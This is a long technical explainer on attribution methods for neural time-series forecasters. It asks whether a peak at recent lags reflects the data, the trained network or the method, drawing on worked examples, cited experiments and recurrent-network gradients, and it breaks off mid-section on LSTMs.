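# Recency in attributions for time-series forecasting models: telling the model's dependence from the method's artefacts

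## What an attribution over past inputs measures, and where a recent peak can come from

A time-series forecaster is a model that maps a window of past values to predictions of future values. Many current forecasters are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters which past values a given forecast depends on. Attribution methods give each input a number, the attribution, meant to express its contribution to the forecast. Plotted against time, these numbers often peak at the latest inputs. The peak can come from the series, the trained network or the attribution method, and the plot looks much the same in all three cases.

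Hourly electricity load is the running example. In *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) trained forecasters on a public record of household consumption. Each forecaster receives the last 168 hours (one week), called the look-back window, and predicts the next 12. An input's lag is its distance back from the forecast origin, with the most recent observed hour at lag 1. A prediction's horizon is the number of steps ahead it lies. The same clock hour on the previous day is at lag 24 for horizon 1 but at lag 13 for horizon 12, so even a forecaster that always relies on that hour will use different lags for different horizons.

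Each hour in this data set has six inputs: consumption, a household identifier and four calendar variables. An attribution method therefore returns 1,008 numbers for one horizon and 12,096 for the whole forecast. According to Nixtla's documentation, one function call in the forecasting library neuralforecast returns an attribution for every lag at every horizon. The discussion below covers only the consumption values, one horizon at a time.

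### Four families of attribution

Write $x_\ell$ for the load at lag $\ell$, $L$ for the length of the window and $f(x)$ for the forecast. The simplest attribution is saliency, the absolute gradient of the output with respect to an input:

$$s_\ell = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell}\right|$$

The absolute gradient at lag $\ell$ measures how fast the forecast changes when the load at that lag changes slightly and all other inputs stay fixed. Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the effect.

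The other three families compare the actual input with a baseline $b$, a reference value that stands for an absent input, such as zero or the training mean. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves the whole window in a straight line from the baseline to its actual values, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

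$$\mathrm{IG}_\ell = (x_\ell - b_\ell)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

These attributions divide the difference between this forecast, $f(x)$, and the baseline forecast, $f(b)$, among the inputs. They add up to exactly $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness or efficiency. In Nixtla's tutorial on monthly airline passengers, the forecast is 418.6 and the baseline forecast is 396.2, so integrated gradients divide a difference of about 22.4 among the inputs. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 gradients, so in practice the totals match only approximately. In the tutorial they agree to within 0.1%.

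Leave-one-out occlusion replaces a single input with its baseline value and records how far the forecast moves:

$$o_\ell = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_\ell \text{ set to } b_\ell)$$

Removing an hour's value from the input is the most literal way to test what the forecast would have been without that hour. Ozyegen and colleagues point out that, although a word can be deleted from a sentence, a forecasting model needs a number at every lag, and zero is a load reading like any other. They instead replaced the value with a mean, taken over either the window or the whole series.

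Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the lags. Let $v(S)$ be the forecast when only the lags in a set $S$ keep their actual values and a replacement fills the rest. The Shapley value of lag $\ell$ is

$$\phi_\ell = \sum_{S \not\ni \ell} \frac{|S|!\,(L-|S|-1)!}{L!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{\ell\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The method reveals the hours one at a time, measures how much the forecast changes when lag $\ell$ appears, and averages that change over all the orders in which the hours can appear. Like integrated gradients, it divides the full difference among the lags, but it calculates their shares differently. An exact calculation needs the forecast for every subset of lags, which for 168 hours means about $4 \times 10^{50}$ forecasts, so in practice software samples some of the orders.

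Shapley values depend on how hidden lags are replaced. Marginal replacement fills a hidden lag without regard to the lags still visible, using either a fixed baseline or random draws from the training data. Conditional replacement fills it with values that are plausible given the visible lags. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the two methods can produce very different attributions for the same model, and that conditional replacement can give a nonzero attribution to an input the model never uses. Below, "Shapley values" means those computed with marginal replacement unless the text says otherwise.

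The formulas look more different than they are. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that occlusion, too, equals the input's displacement from the baseline times an average gradient. The same holds for each step in a Shapley calculation. So integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all multiply $x_\ell - b_\ell$ by some average of the gradient, and they disagree only about where the other inputs stand while $x_\ell$ moves. Integrated gradients move all of them together. Occlusion leaves the others at their actual values. Shapley values average over every mixture of actual and baseline values. Saliency drops the displacement altogether, and Ancona and colleagues accordingly class gradients as "local" attributions and the baseline methods as "global" ones. (Confusingly, other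 writers call any explanation of a single forecast local.)

### Linear forecasters as a yardstick

Now take a linear forecaster, $f(x) = c + \sum_\ell w_\ell x_\ell$. Its gradient with respect to $x_\ell$ is the weight $w_\ell$, whatever the window contains. Averaging a constant changes nothing, so the differences between the three baseline methods vanish:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = w_\ell, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_\ell = o_\ell = \phi_\ell = w_\ell\,(x_\ell - b_\ell)$$

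*Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) proves the Shapley part for autoregressive models, which are linear forecasters that use a series' own past. Restoring a masked lag changes the forecast by the same amount whichever other lags are visible, so the order in which lags are revealed does not matter. If the replacement is drawn at random instead of fixed at one value, $b_\ell$ is the mean of the draws.

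Suppose a model forecasts the next hour's load, in megawatts, as $0.5x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.4x_{24}$, where $x_k$ is the reading at lag $k$. The readings at lags 1, 2 and 24 are 52, 50 and 60, and the baseline is the training mean, 50. The forecast is 55 and the baseline forecast is 50, so the formula divides a difference of 5 among the inputs. Lag 1 gets $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, lag 2 gets 0 because its reading equals the mean, and lag 24 gets $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. Saliency returns the weights themselves, so it peaks at lag 1. Both maps are correct, since the forecast is most sensitive to the latest reading but is above average today mainly because of yesterday's high reading.

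The baseline methods also give different attributions when the function is curved. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero. The numbers below for integrated gradients and Shapley values are theirs, and the others follow from the formulas above.

| Method | Linear example: lags 1, 2, 24 | Share of lag 1 | Cube example: lags 1, 2 | Share of lag 1 |
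|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 50% | 108, 108 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0, 4 | 20% | 180, 36 | 83% |
| Occlusion | 1, 0, 4 | 20% | 215, 91 | 70% |
| Shapley values | 1, 0, 4 | 20% | 170, 46 | 79% |

The cube treats its two inputs identically, yet the latest one receives between half and five sixths of the credit, depending on the method. (Occlusion's two values also sum to 306, although the forecast rose by only 216.) None of these shares can be singled out as the true one, because each is the correct answer to a different question. A linear forecaster leaves no such ambiguity. Its correct attribution is known in closed form, so linear models can be used to test the methods.

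*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to its own method, which estimates a Shapley value for each variable at each lag by sampling. The test model was DLinear, which splits a series into a moving average and a remainder, forecasts each linearly and adds the results. On weather, transformer-temperature and exchange-rate data, the sampled values had a correlation of 1.00 with the closed form, gradient times $(x-b)$. A rival estimator, which tests each input only in combination with a small set of related ones, reached 0.87 to 0.99 and misplaced the centre of the attribution map by up to half a lag. A check like this can expose a faulty estimator, but it can't show that the method is accurate on a network with strong curvature, where the closed form no longer applies. It also doesn't test whether the model's weights are any good.

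### From a single map to a time profile

One map explains one forecast, and it depends on the day. To describe a forecaster, analysts average attribution magnitudes over many windows. The result is a time profile:

$$g(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|a_\ell^{(n)}\right|$$

where $a_\ell^{(n)}$ is the attribution of lag $\ell$ in window $n$. The magnitudes matter, because positive and negative attributions at the same lag would otherwise cancel.

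For a linear forecaster, the profile of any baseline method is $|w_\ell|$ times the average distance of $x_\ell$ from its baseline. If the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and the baseline is the training mean, that average distance is the same at every lag, so the profile has the same shape as $|w_\ell|$, as does the saliency profile. The disagreement over lag 1 in the load example, 50% against 20%, is therefore specific to one day and would disappear when averaged over a year of windows. If two averaged profiles of a linear forecaster still differ in shape, something other than the weights is contributing.

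Two numbers summarise a profile. One is the share of its mass on the last $k$ steps, and the other is the mass-weighted mean position:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} g(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} g(\ell)}, \qquad \bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, g(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} g(\ell)}$$

Attribution spread evenly over the window gives $R_k = k/L$ and $\bar\ell = (L+1)/2$. For the 168-hour window, that is 14% on the last day and a mean lag of 84.5 hours. Recency concentration means more mass on the latest steps than an even spread gives. The comparison is essential because a 60% share on the last 24 steps is far above an even share in a window of 168 steps but below it in a window of 36.

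Neither the mean lag nor the share on the last few steps is enough alone. The example forecaster has weights at lags 1, 2 and 24, but its averaged profile has a mean lag of 10.3, where the model has no weight. The share on the last two steps is 60%, and a reader who saw only that figure would infer a short memory and miss the large daily term. Zhao and colleagues report the mean position, or centroid, with an entropy-based measure of how peaked the profile is, and still note that one centroid cannot resolve the structure they see. They also count positions from the oldest input, so a higher figure in their tables means more recent. A reader comparing papers has to check both the direction of counting and what the profile averages. Their main version attributes the reduction in forecast error rather than the forecast itself, though switching to the forecast moved the centroids by no more than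 0.3 lags.

Some published "recency" figures describe attention weights, the proportions in which a transformer network mixes information from past positions, rather than attributions. For example, *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) reports a median recency share of 95% in attention weights over 42 held-out accident scenarios, with every scenario above 90%. The paper presents these weights as descriptive evidence and warns that the row of weights behind the figure does not cover the full prediction.

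### Three sources of a recent peak

Attributions for forecasters often concentrate on recent inputs, but Zhao and colleagues found nearly flat profiles for most of the real forecasters they examined. Where this concentration appears, it has three possible sources.

The series may be best forecast from its recent values. In a first-order autoregression, for instance, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value, plus noise. Once the value at lag 1 is known, older values add nothing to the next-step forecast, so a good forecaster's attribution profile will have a single spike at lag 1.

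Alternatively, the trained network may over-rely on recent values. Suppose a load series has a strong daily cycle and the best forecast for the next hour depends heavily on lag 24, but the network has learned little more than to repeat the last reading. Its forecasts will be reasonably accurate for most of the night but will trail the actual load as it rises each morning. A perfectly accurate attribution of this network also has a spike at lag 1.

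A recent peak can also come from the attribution method, and the closed form shows one way. If a linear forecaster has equal weights on all 168 lags, the series is a random walk, and the baseline is the oldest value in each window, then the last day gets about 21% of the profile, although it has only 14% of the weight. This happens because recent values have had more time to drift from the baseline. The same forecaster's saliency profile is flat.

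In the first two sources, the model's forecast does depend on the latest inputs, so a faithful attribution, one that reflects what the model computes, should have a recent peak. The data justify that dependence only in the first. A better attribution method can therefore remove the third source, but it cannot distinguish the first from the second. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) similarly points out that a large attribution to promotions means that the model relies on the promotion input, but is not evidence that promotions raise sales.

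Published analyses tend not to separate these. Hriez (2026), in *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, studied a forecaster of server-room temperature that adds a recurrent network to a seasonal linear model. Shapley-based values, integrated gradients and permutation importance (the rise in error after shuffling an input) all favoured the network's most recent inputs, and their scores correlated at 0.93 or higher. Hriez concludes that the model captures meaningful thermal dependencies. The agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one method, although methods also agree when they share a bias. It has no bearing on whether the dependence is meaningful, because integrated gradients and Shapley values that use the same baseline agree perfectly for any linear forecaster, however badly fitted.

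An attribution map alone cannot show whether a recent peak comes from the series or from the network. *Explainable spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* describes a forecaster of fine-particle pollution in twelve cities of Bangladesh that uses a 21-day window. Its gradient profile stays near zero for inputs 9 to 21 days old and climbs steeply to the last day. The developers then retrained the model with shorter windows. The share of variance it explained was 0.666 with the original 21 days, 0.667 with ten and 0.663 with seven. The older two weeks therefore add almost nothing to this kind of network's accuracy, so the near-zero gradients there are not an error. The retraining does not show whether the data justify so steep a climb within the last week.

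On synthetic data, the best possible prediction is known, so an analyst can also check whether a network that relies heavily on lag 1 is close to it. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) splits a forecaster's expected error into the risk inherent in the data and the forecaster's distance from the best prediction. In one of its control runs, deleting the latest input of a first-order autoregression left the inherent risk unchanged, and the whole increase in error came from the forecaster moving further from the best prediction.

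The three sources can occur together. Suppose the best forecaster for a load series would have 60% of its profile on the last day, the trained network has 75% there, and the attribution method inflates this to 90%. The analyst sees only the 90%, of which 60 percentage points are warranted, 15 are the network's over-reliance on the last day, and 15 are an artefact of the method.

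## When the most recent values really do determine the forecast

The breakdown at the end of the last section assumed that the best forecaster for a load series would put 60% of its profile on the last day. Nobody knows the true figure for real load. For a few simple processes, though, the best forecast is a known formula, and a faithful attribution should return that formula's weights.

### Three rules with known weights

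Take the first-order autoregression from the previous section, with a coefficient of 0.9 and each reading measured as a deviation from the mean. Applying the coefficient once per step gives the best forecast at horizon $h$:

$$f_h(x) = 0.9^h\, x_1$$

The forecast depends only on lag 1 at every horizon, but the weight on that lag falls from 0.90 one hour ahead to 0.28 twelve hours ahead and 0.08 a day ahead. If the last reading is 10 megawatts above the mean, the forecast is 9 megawatts above the mean for the next hour and 0.8 megawatts above it for 24 hours ahead. A profile expressed in shares puts 100% on lag 1 in both cases, which hides how close the day-ahead forecast is to the mean whatever the input. Comparisons of recency across horizons therefore need the raw magnitudes as well as the shares.

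In this process, the reading at lag 5 has a correlation of 0.59 with the next value, but it gets no weight once lag 1 is known. A strong correlation between an old input and the target is therefore no reason to expect that input to receive attribution.

Exponential smoothing spreads the weight a little further. The forecast is an average of all past readings, with weights that shrink by a constant factor per step. With a rate of 0.3:

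$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell \ge 1} 0.3 \times 0.7^{\,\ell-1}\, x_\ell$$

The first five weights are 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, which add up to 83% of the total. This kind of rule gives the best forecast when the level of a series drifts as a random walk and each reading adds noise to it. Averaging cancels some of the noise, and the decaying weights keep the average close to the current level. Because the drift is unpredictable, the forecast is the same at all horizons, and its weights do not shrink at longer horizons as the autoregression's do.

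A seasonal-naive rule repeats the value from one period earlier. With hourly data and a period of 24, the forecast for the next hour is the reading at lag 24, and no other input matters. The forecast for 24 hours ahead is the reading at lag 1, the most recent one.

| Rule | Horizon | Weight on lag 1 | Share on last five lags | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 100% | 1 |
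| Autoregression, 0.9 | 24 | 0.08 | 100% | 1 |
| Smoothing, 0.3 | any | 0.30 | 83% | 3.3 |
| Seasonal naive, 24 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 24 |
| Seasonal naive, 24 | 24 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The last two rows show how averaging attributions over horizons can mislead. Averaged over horizons 1 to 24, the seasonal rule's attribution is split equally among the last 24 lags, with none on earlier lags. In a 168-hour window, the last day therefore gets 100% of the attribution, compared with 14% if it were spread evenly. This looks like the profile of a forecaster with a short memory, but the rule only copies the previous day's values.

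### Withholding old data and measuring the error

No formula gives the right weights for real series, but an analyst can measure a model's reliance on old data without any attribution method by withholding the oldest values and recording how much the error grows. Time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained once on many series and applied to new ones without retraining, suit this test because most of them accept windows of different lengths.

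Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *t0*, tested their own foundation model on twelve combinations of data set and forecast length, keeping only the most recent 64, 128 and so on up to 8,192 points of each series. They scored the probabilistic forecasts against those from the longest setting. With 1,024 points, the model was within 5% of its full accuracy. With 64 points, accuracy fell by 42% on hourly series but only 3.7% on daily and slower ones. Meyer and colleagues attribute the gap to seasonal cycles, because 64 points cover less than three days of hourly data but nine weeks of daily data. Part of the gap may also come from the length of the series, since many were too short for the larger limits to remove anything.

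On one data set, which recorded covid deaths, forecasts from the last 64 points were 22% better than forecasts from the full history of 182. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the early pandemic, whose dynamics were a poor guide to what came later. Concentrating strongly on recent inputs would have improved the forecasts here.

The pattern is smoother in monthly data. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared Google's foundation model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Each method forecast 18 months from the last 24, 48 or 96 months, or from the full history (median length 281 months). The errors below are divided by the average error of a seasonal-naive rule on each series' full past, so only the amount of history given to the method changes along a row.

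| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-Bolt (foundation model) | 1.158 | 1.023 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| AutoARIMA (classical, fitted to each series) | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

The seasonal-naive row is constant because the rule uses only the last 12 months. TimesFM-3 is 13% worse with two years of data than with the full history, but only 3% worse with four years, so most of its gain from history comes from the recent part. AutoARIMA is 25% worse with two years than with the full history.

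These experiments cut the input of a model that is already trained. Retraining with a different window instead tests whether a given kind of network can learn anything useful from the extra values. In *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting*, Ahuja, Prateek and colleagues (2026) trained PatchTST, a transformer that groups consecutive values into patches, on hourly readings from an electricity transformer. Its squared error was 0.385 with a 720-hour window and 0.647 with a 3,000-hour window, a rise of 68%. The error also rose on two other data sets, by 73% for a second electricity transformer and by 277% for exchange rates. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that distant history is mostly noise, which obscures the recent signal.

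The paper's appendix weakens that conclusion. With up to 100 passes over the data instead of 10, and a different learning-rate schedule, the errors on the first data set were 0.395 and 0.426, a gap of about 8%. The old values were the same under both training schedules, so most of the original increase in error there came from the schedule. The longer window also leaves less to train on, since the 8,640 training hours the paper reports yield about 7,800 different windows of 720 hours but only about 5,500 of 3,000. All the runs used a single random seed. The result suggests that a network may use a long window badly, but it is much weaker evidence that the old values are useless.

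### Why shortening is gentler than masking

Masking values inside the window is the more common way to test an attribution, but shortening the window disturbs a model less if it was trained on windows of many lengths. A short window is an ordinary input to such a model, whereas a window with holes, or with the mean pasted over half its values, may resemble nothing in the training data. The error then reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. Ebrahim and colleagues describe how the TimesFM-3 software pads a short series on the left and marks the padding as absent, so no invented values enter the forecast.

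Meyer and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same twelve combinations. Their model is designed to handle missing values and uses a marker for each absent point, but hiding half of the points still raised the error by 31% when the hidden points were scattered and by 28% when they formed blocks. With three quarters hidden, the increases were 56% and 42%. The larger error from scattered gaps is surprising, and Meyer and colleagues had expected the opposite. A scattered gap has visible neighbours with much the same value, so it should remove less information than a solid block. They attribute the reversal to the model's patches of 32 points, because scattered gaps damage every patch while blocks leave most of them whole.

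The contrast is larger on the covid data set. Dropping the oldest 118 of its 182 points improved the forecasts by 22%, while masking a scattered 75% of the points multiplied the error by 6.5. This comparison is confounded because scattered masking also hides some of the most recent points, and losing those would hurt the forecasts even if the mask itself did no harm.

Shortening the input window does little harm only when the lengths compared are within the range the model trained on. Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, tested nine foundation models on ten tasks with very long series. Their skill score is the percentage by which a model's error falls below that of the seasonal-naive rule. Cutting the window from each model's trained length, which ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 steps, to 512 steps lowered the score by 1.8 to 4.0 points.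 Extending the window beyond the trained length often made forecasts much worse. TiRex, trained on 2,048 steps, scored 37.0 at that length and −33.4 at about twice the length. The added values were real readings from the same series, so the drop reflects the unfamiliar input length and doesn't show whether old data help.

Not every forecaster can be tested by shortening its input window and measuring the rise in error. A linear model with one weight per lag needs all its inputs, so shortening its window means either filling the gap or retraining. If a model does accept a shorter window, a small rise in error shows only that it can forecast nearly as well without the old values. It may still use them when the full window is available.

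### Recognising the process and forecasting from it

The AutoARIMA row in the M4 table suggests that old data can also be needed to select and fit a model that then gives it little weight. AutoARIMA selects and fits a small classical model to each series. The fitted model's forecast depends mostly on the last few values and the values one season back. AutoARIMA still lost 25% of its accuracy with a two-year history, because two yearly cycles are too few to fit a seasonal model.

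Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, argue that neural forecasters trained on many series face the same two jobs within a single forecast. One is generative process identification, which means working out which process produced the window. The other is conditional forecasting, predicting the next value from recent ones once the process is known. Suppose each series comes from a process with parameters $\theta$, and write $y$ for the next value. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of $y$ given the window $x$, and it splits as follows:

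$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \int \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]}_{\text{conditional forecasting}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta \mid x)}_{\text{identification}}\; d\theta$$

The best forecast is an average of the forecasts under each candidate process, weighted by how probable that process is given the window. Once the process is known, forecasting may need only a few recent values, but identifying the process can draw on any part of the series, however old, as long as the process has not changed.

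To illustrate the formula, suppose a utility has equal numbers of two kinds of customer. A deviation from mean load is followed on average by 0.3 of that deviation for one kind and −0.3 of it for the other. The noise has variance 1. Both processes are first-order, so only lag 1 matters once the customer's kind is known. But lag 1 alone doesn't reveal the kind, because both kinds' readings have the same spread. The forecasts $0.3x_1$ and $-0.3x_1$ are therefore equally probable and cancel, so the best forecast from lag 1 alone is the mean, whatever the last reading was.

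A longer window settles the question, because neighbouring readings tend to have the same sign for the first kind of customer and opposite signs for the second. Bayes' rule gives the best forecast exactly:

$$f(x) = 0.3\,x_1 \tanh(0.3\,S), \qquad S = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} x_\ell\, x_{\ell+1}$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1 and equals the difference between the two probabilities. In a typical 168-hour window from the first kind of customer, $S$ is about 55 and the hyperbolic tangent is 1 to more than ten decimal places. The forecast is then $0.3x_1$, as it would be if the customer's type were known.

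Butera and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let every process have order $P$, so that the next value depends on the last $P$ values plus noise $\varepsilon$. Assume also that those $P$ values do not always settle which process is at work, and that the remaining candidates disagree about the forecast. Then a window longer than $P$ is necessary to reach the minimum error. For a window of $W \ge P$ values, the best attainable squared error is

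$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_1,\dots,x_P,\theta]\;\big|\;x_1,\dots,x_W\big)\Big] + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The first term is the disagreement among the processes that are still plausible after $W$ values, and the second is the noise, which no window can remove. At $W = P$ the assumption makes the first term positive, which is the key step in the proof. With fewer than $P$ values, the forecaster lacks an input that the process may need. For the two kinds of customer, the error with a one-hour window is 1.10, compared with a minimum of 1. The theorem doesn't specify how much longer the window has to be, because that depends on how similar the candidate processes are.

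They also checked the effect by simulation, using 1,000 series of 10,000 steps, each generated by its own nonlinear process of order 2. Small recurrent networks trained separately on each series came close to the minimum error with a window of two values. A single such network trained on all the series together needed a much longer window to come close. No value older than lag 2 has any direct influence in these data, so the additional values can only have helped to identify the process.

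A variant of the shared network supports that reading. It received the most recent values plus a separate block of 46 older ones. The block came from a random earlier position during training and from 50 steps before the window in the test. With this block, two recent values were again enough to come near the minimum. The block helped in the same way for processes of order 4 and 6, although the gap to the minimum was larger.

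The linear benchmark from the previous section has a further limit: the best forecast across many linear processes is not linear, because the probabilities in the average depend on the window. When Butera and colleagues fitted one linear model to many second-order series, its error stayed above the minimum even with 300 inputs. Separate linear models fitted to 300 observations each came close to the minimum. A linear forecaster shared among series can therefore do little to identify the process behind each one, so comparing an attribution method with the closed form on such a model does not test how the method treats inputs used for identification.

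### Two-week-old context in pretrained forecasters

Simulated series are built to have this structure, but real ones may not, so Butera and colleagues tested two published foundation models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, on real data. They used four hourly data sets: road traffic in San Diego, electricity use by Irish businesses, and temperature and solar radiation across the United States. The models forecast the next 24 hours. In one condition, they received an ordinary window of increasing length. In the other, they received the last 24 hours joined to an older block of increasing length, which ended 336 hours (two weeks) before those 24 hours began.

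On most of the data sets, a two-week gap in the input did not remove most of the benefit of a long window, as it should have if long windows help only because distant events influence the future through an unbroken chain. The error followed a similar trend whether the additional values were adjacent to the window or two weeks older. Butera and colleagues conclude that both models use part of the input to infer the process, and that on these data a short recent window can be enough for the rest of the forecasting task.

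The test has two weaknesses. Neither model had trained on spliced inputs, and some forecasts came out shifted up or down, possibly because of the seam. More seriously, the gap was two weeks, a whole number of days and weeks, so every hour of the old block keeps its place in the daily and weekly cycles after splicing. A model that simply copies the pattern of earlier days would therefore benefit from the old block too. Such copying could count as a crude form of identification, since it recovers the shape of the customer's day, but a seasonal-naive rule does the same thing and depends directly on particular old hours. A gap of, say, 341 hours would have helped to separate identification from this direct dependence.

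This objection applies less to their experiments with purpose-built networks. In these networks, a separate module condensed an old block of 720 hours into a short summary. They chose the block's position at random during training, so the network could not depend on a fixed alignment. With short recent windows, these networks often matched the accuracy that standard networks reached only with much longer windows.

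The amount of history a forecaster needs to identify a process also depends on what else it was trained on. In simulations, a network trained on processes of several orders did worse on any one of them than a network trained on that order alone when both used the same short window. A longer window closed the gap. On the real data, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL needed much longer windows to match a PatchTST trained on the target data set. The attribution profile that is justified may therefore depend on the forecaster's training as well as the series. A forecaster built for one substation can need only the last few hours, while a foundation model forecasting the same substation may benefit from the whole month.

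### Many small contributions

Butera and colleagues computed no attributions, so we can only infer what their result implies for time profiles. The formula for the two kinds of customer allows an exact check. For a typical 168-hour window from the first kind, with a last reading of 2, the forecast is 0.6. The saliency is 0.3 for lag 1 and zero to more than ten decimal places for every older hour, because no small change to one reading can change which type the customer is classified as. Occluding the older hours one at a time with a zero baseline also leaves the forecast at 0.6, but setting them all to zero together lowers it to 0.

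Integrated gradients do a little better here because the path from the baseline passes through windows in which the type is still uncertain. With a zero baseline, they attribute about 81% of the forecast to the direct effect of lag 1 and spread the other 19% over the whole week, at an average of 0.1% an hour. The resulting map accurately shows a sharp recent peak and a low, wide tail.

A reader of that map might cut the window to 24 hours, which keeps the peak and loses only a tail of tiny values. By a normal approximation, a single day of readings indicates the wrong customer type in somewhat fewer than one window in ten, and the forecast then has the wrong sign. With the full week, this almost never happens. The map is accurate but doesn't show this problem, because it scores each hour separately and the errors come from removing 144 hours at once.

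Old inputs can also matter jointly when the model doesn't use them to identify anything, because many small weights add up. The standard model for the volatility of asset prices forecasts tomorrow's value from the averages over the last day, the last week (five trading days) and the last month (22 trading days). Suppose the three coefficients are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The latest day then has 52% of the total weight, the next four days have 31% between them, and the 17 oldest days have about 1% each. A one-week window would discard those 17 days and, with them, 17% of the weight.

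A model with this profile can still forecast well. Brini (2026) reports in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* that the three averages approximate the dependence in volatility, which decays slowly and persists for months. On 50 stocks, currencies and futures, six of the nine foundation models he tested did not beat a logarithmic version of this model at any horizon.

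## Recurrent networks: forgetting in the model and vanishing gradients in the map

In the volatility model and the simpler rules before it, past values reach the forecast directly through fixed weights, whereas in a recurrent network an old value first has to pass through every later step. Along the way, the network's use of that value and the gradient used to compute its saliency can both fade, often but not always together.

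### How an old value reaches the forecast

A recurrent network reads the window one value at a time, starting with the oldest. It carries a state, a list of numbers, and at each step combines the state with the new value to produce the next state. It then computes the forecast from the final state alone. In the 168-hour load window, the reading at lag 24 enters the state and goes through 23 more updates before the forecast.

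Write $h_\ell$ for the state just after the network has read lag $\ell$, so that $h_1$ is the final state. In the simplest version, with trained weights $W$, $U$ and $V$:

$$h_\ell = \tanh(W h_{\ell+1} + U x_\ell), \qquad f(x) = V h_1$$

The only route from $x_\ell$ to the forecast runs through $h_\ell$, $h_{\ell-1}$ and so on down to $h_1$. The chain rule therefore gives the gradient as a product:

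$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_1}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial h_2}\,\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_3}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{\ell-1}}{\partial h_\ell}}_{\ell-1\ \text{factors}}\;\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial x_\ell}$$

Saliency at lag $\ell$ is the absolute value of this product. The product contains none of the middle factors for the latest reading and 167 of them for the oldest of 168 readings. If these factors are typically smaller than 1, saliency falls exponentially with lag, which is the vanishing gradient problem.

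When the state is a single number, each factor is the recurrent weight times the slope of the hyperbolic tangent. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through an example with a recurrent weight of 0.5. The slope never exceeds 1, so the gradient at least halves with every step, and at most one part in eight million remains by lag 24. The effect of a large change to the input also at least halves with every step, because the hyperbolic tangent never enlarges the difference between two values. The network has therefore forgotten yesterday's reading, and a map that shows nothing at lag 24 is correct.

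### What a forget gate does to the gradient

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, slows this decay with a second state, the cell state $c_\ell$, which it updates by scaling and adding:

$$c_\ell = F_\ell\, c_{\ell+1} + I_\ell\, \tilde c_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = O_\ell \tanh(c_\ell)$$

The forget gate $F_\ell$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old cell state stays. The input gate $I_\ell$ sets how much of the new candidate value $\tilde c_\ell$ enters, and the output gate $O_\ell$ how much of the cell state shows in $h_\ell$. Along the cell state, the derivative from one step to the next is simply the forget gate. After 50 steps with a gate of 0.9, the surviving fraction is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. Small differences in the gate matter a great deal:

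| Forget gate | Left at lag 24 | Left at lag 51 | Left at lag 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.0007 | 0.0000002 | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The value 0.73 corresponds to a standard starting point for training, a forget-gate bias of 1.

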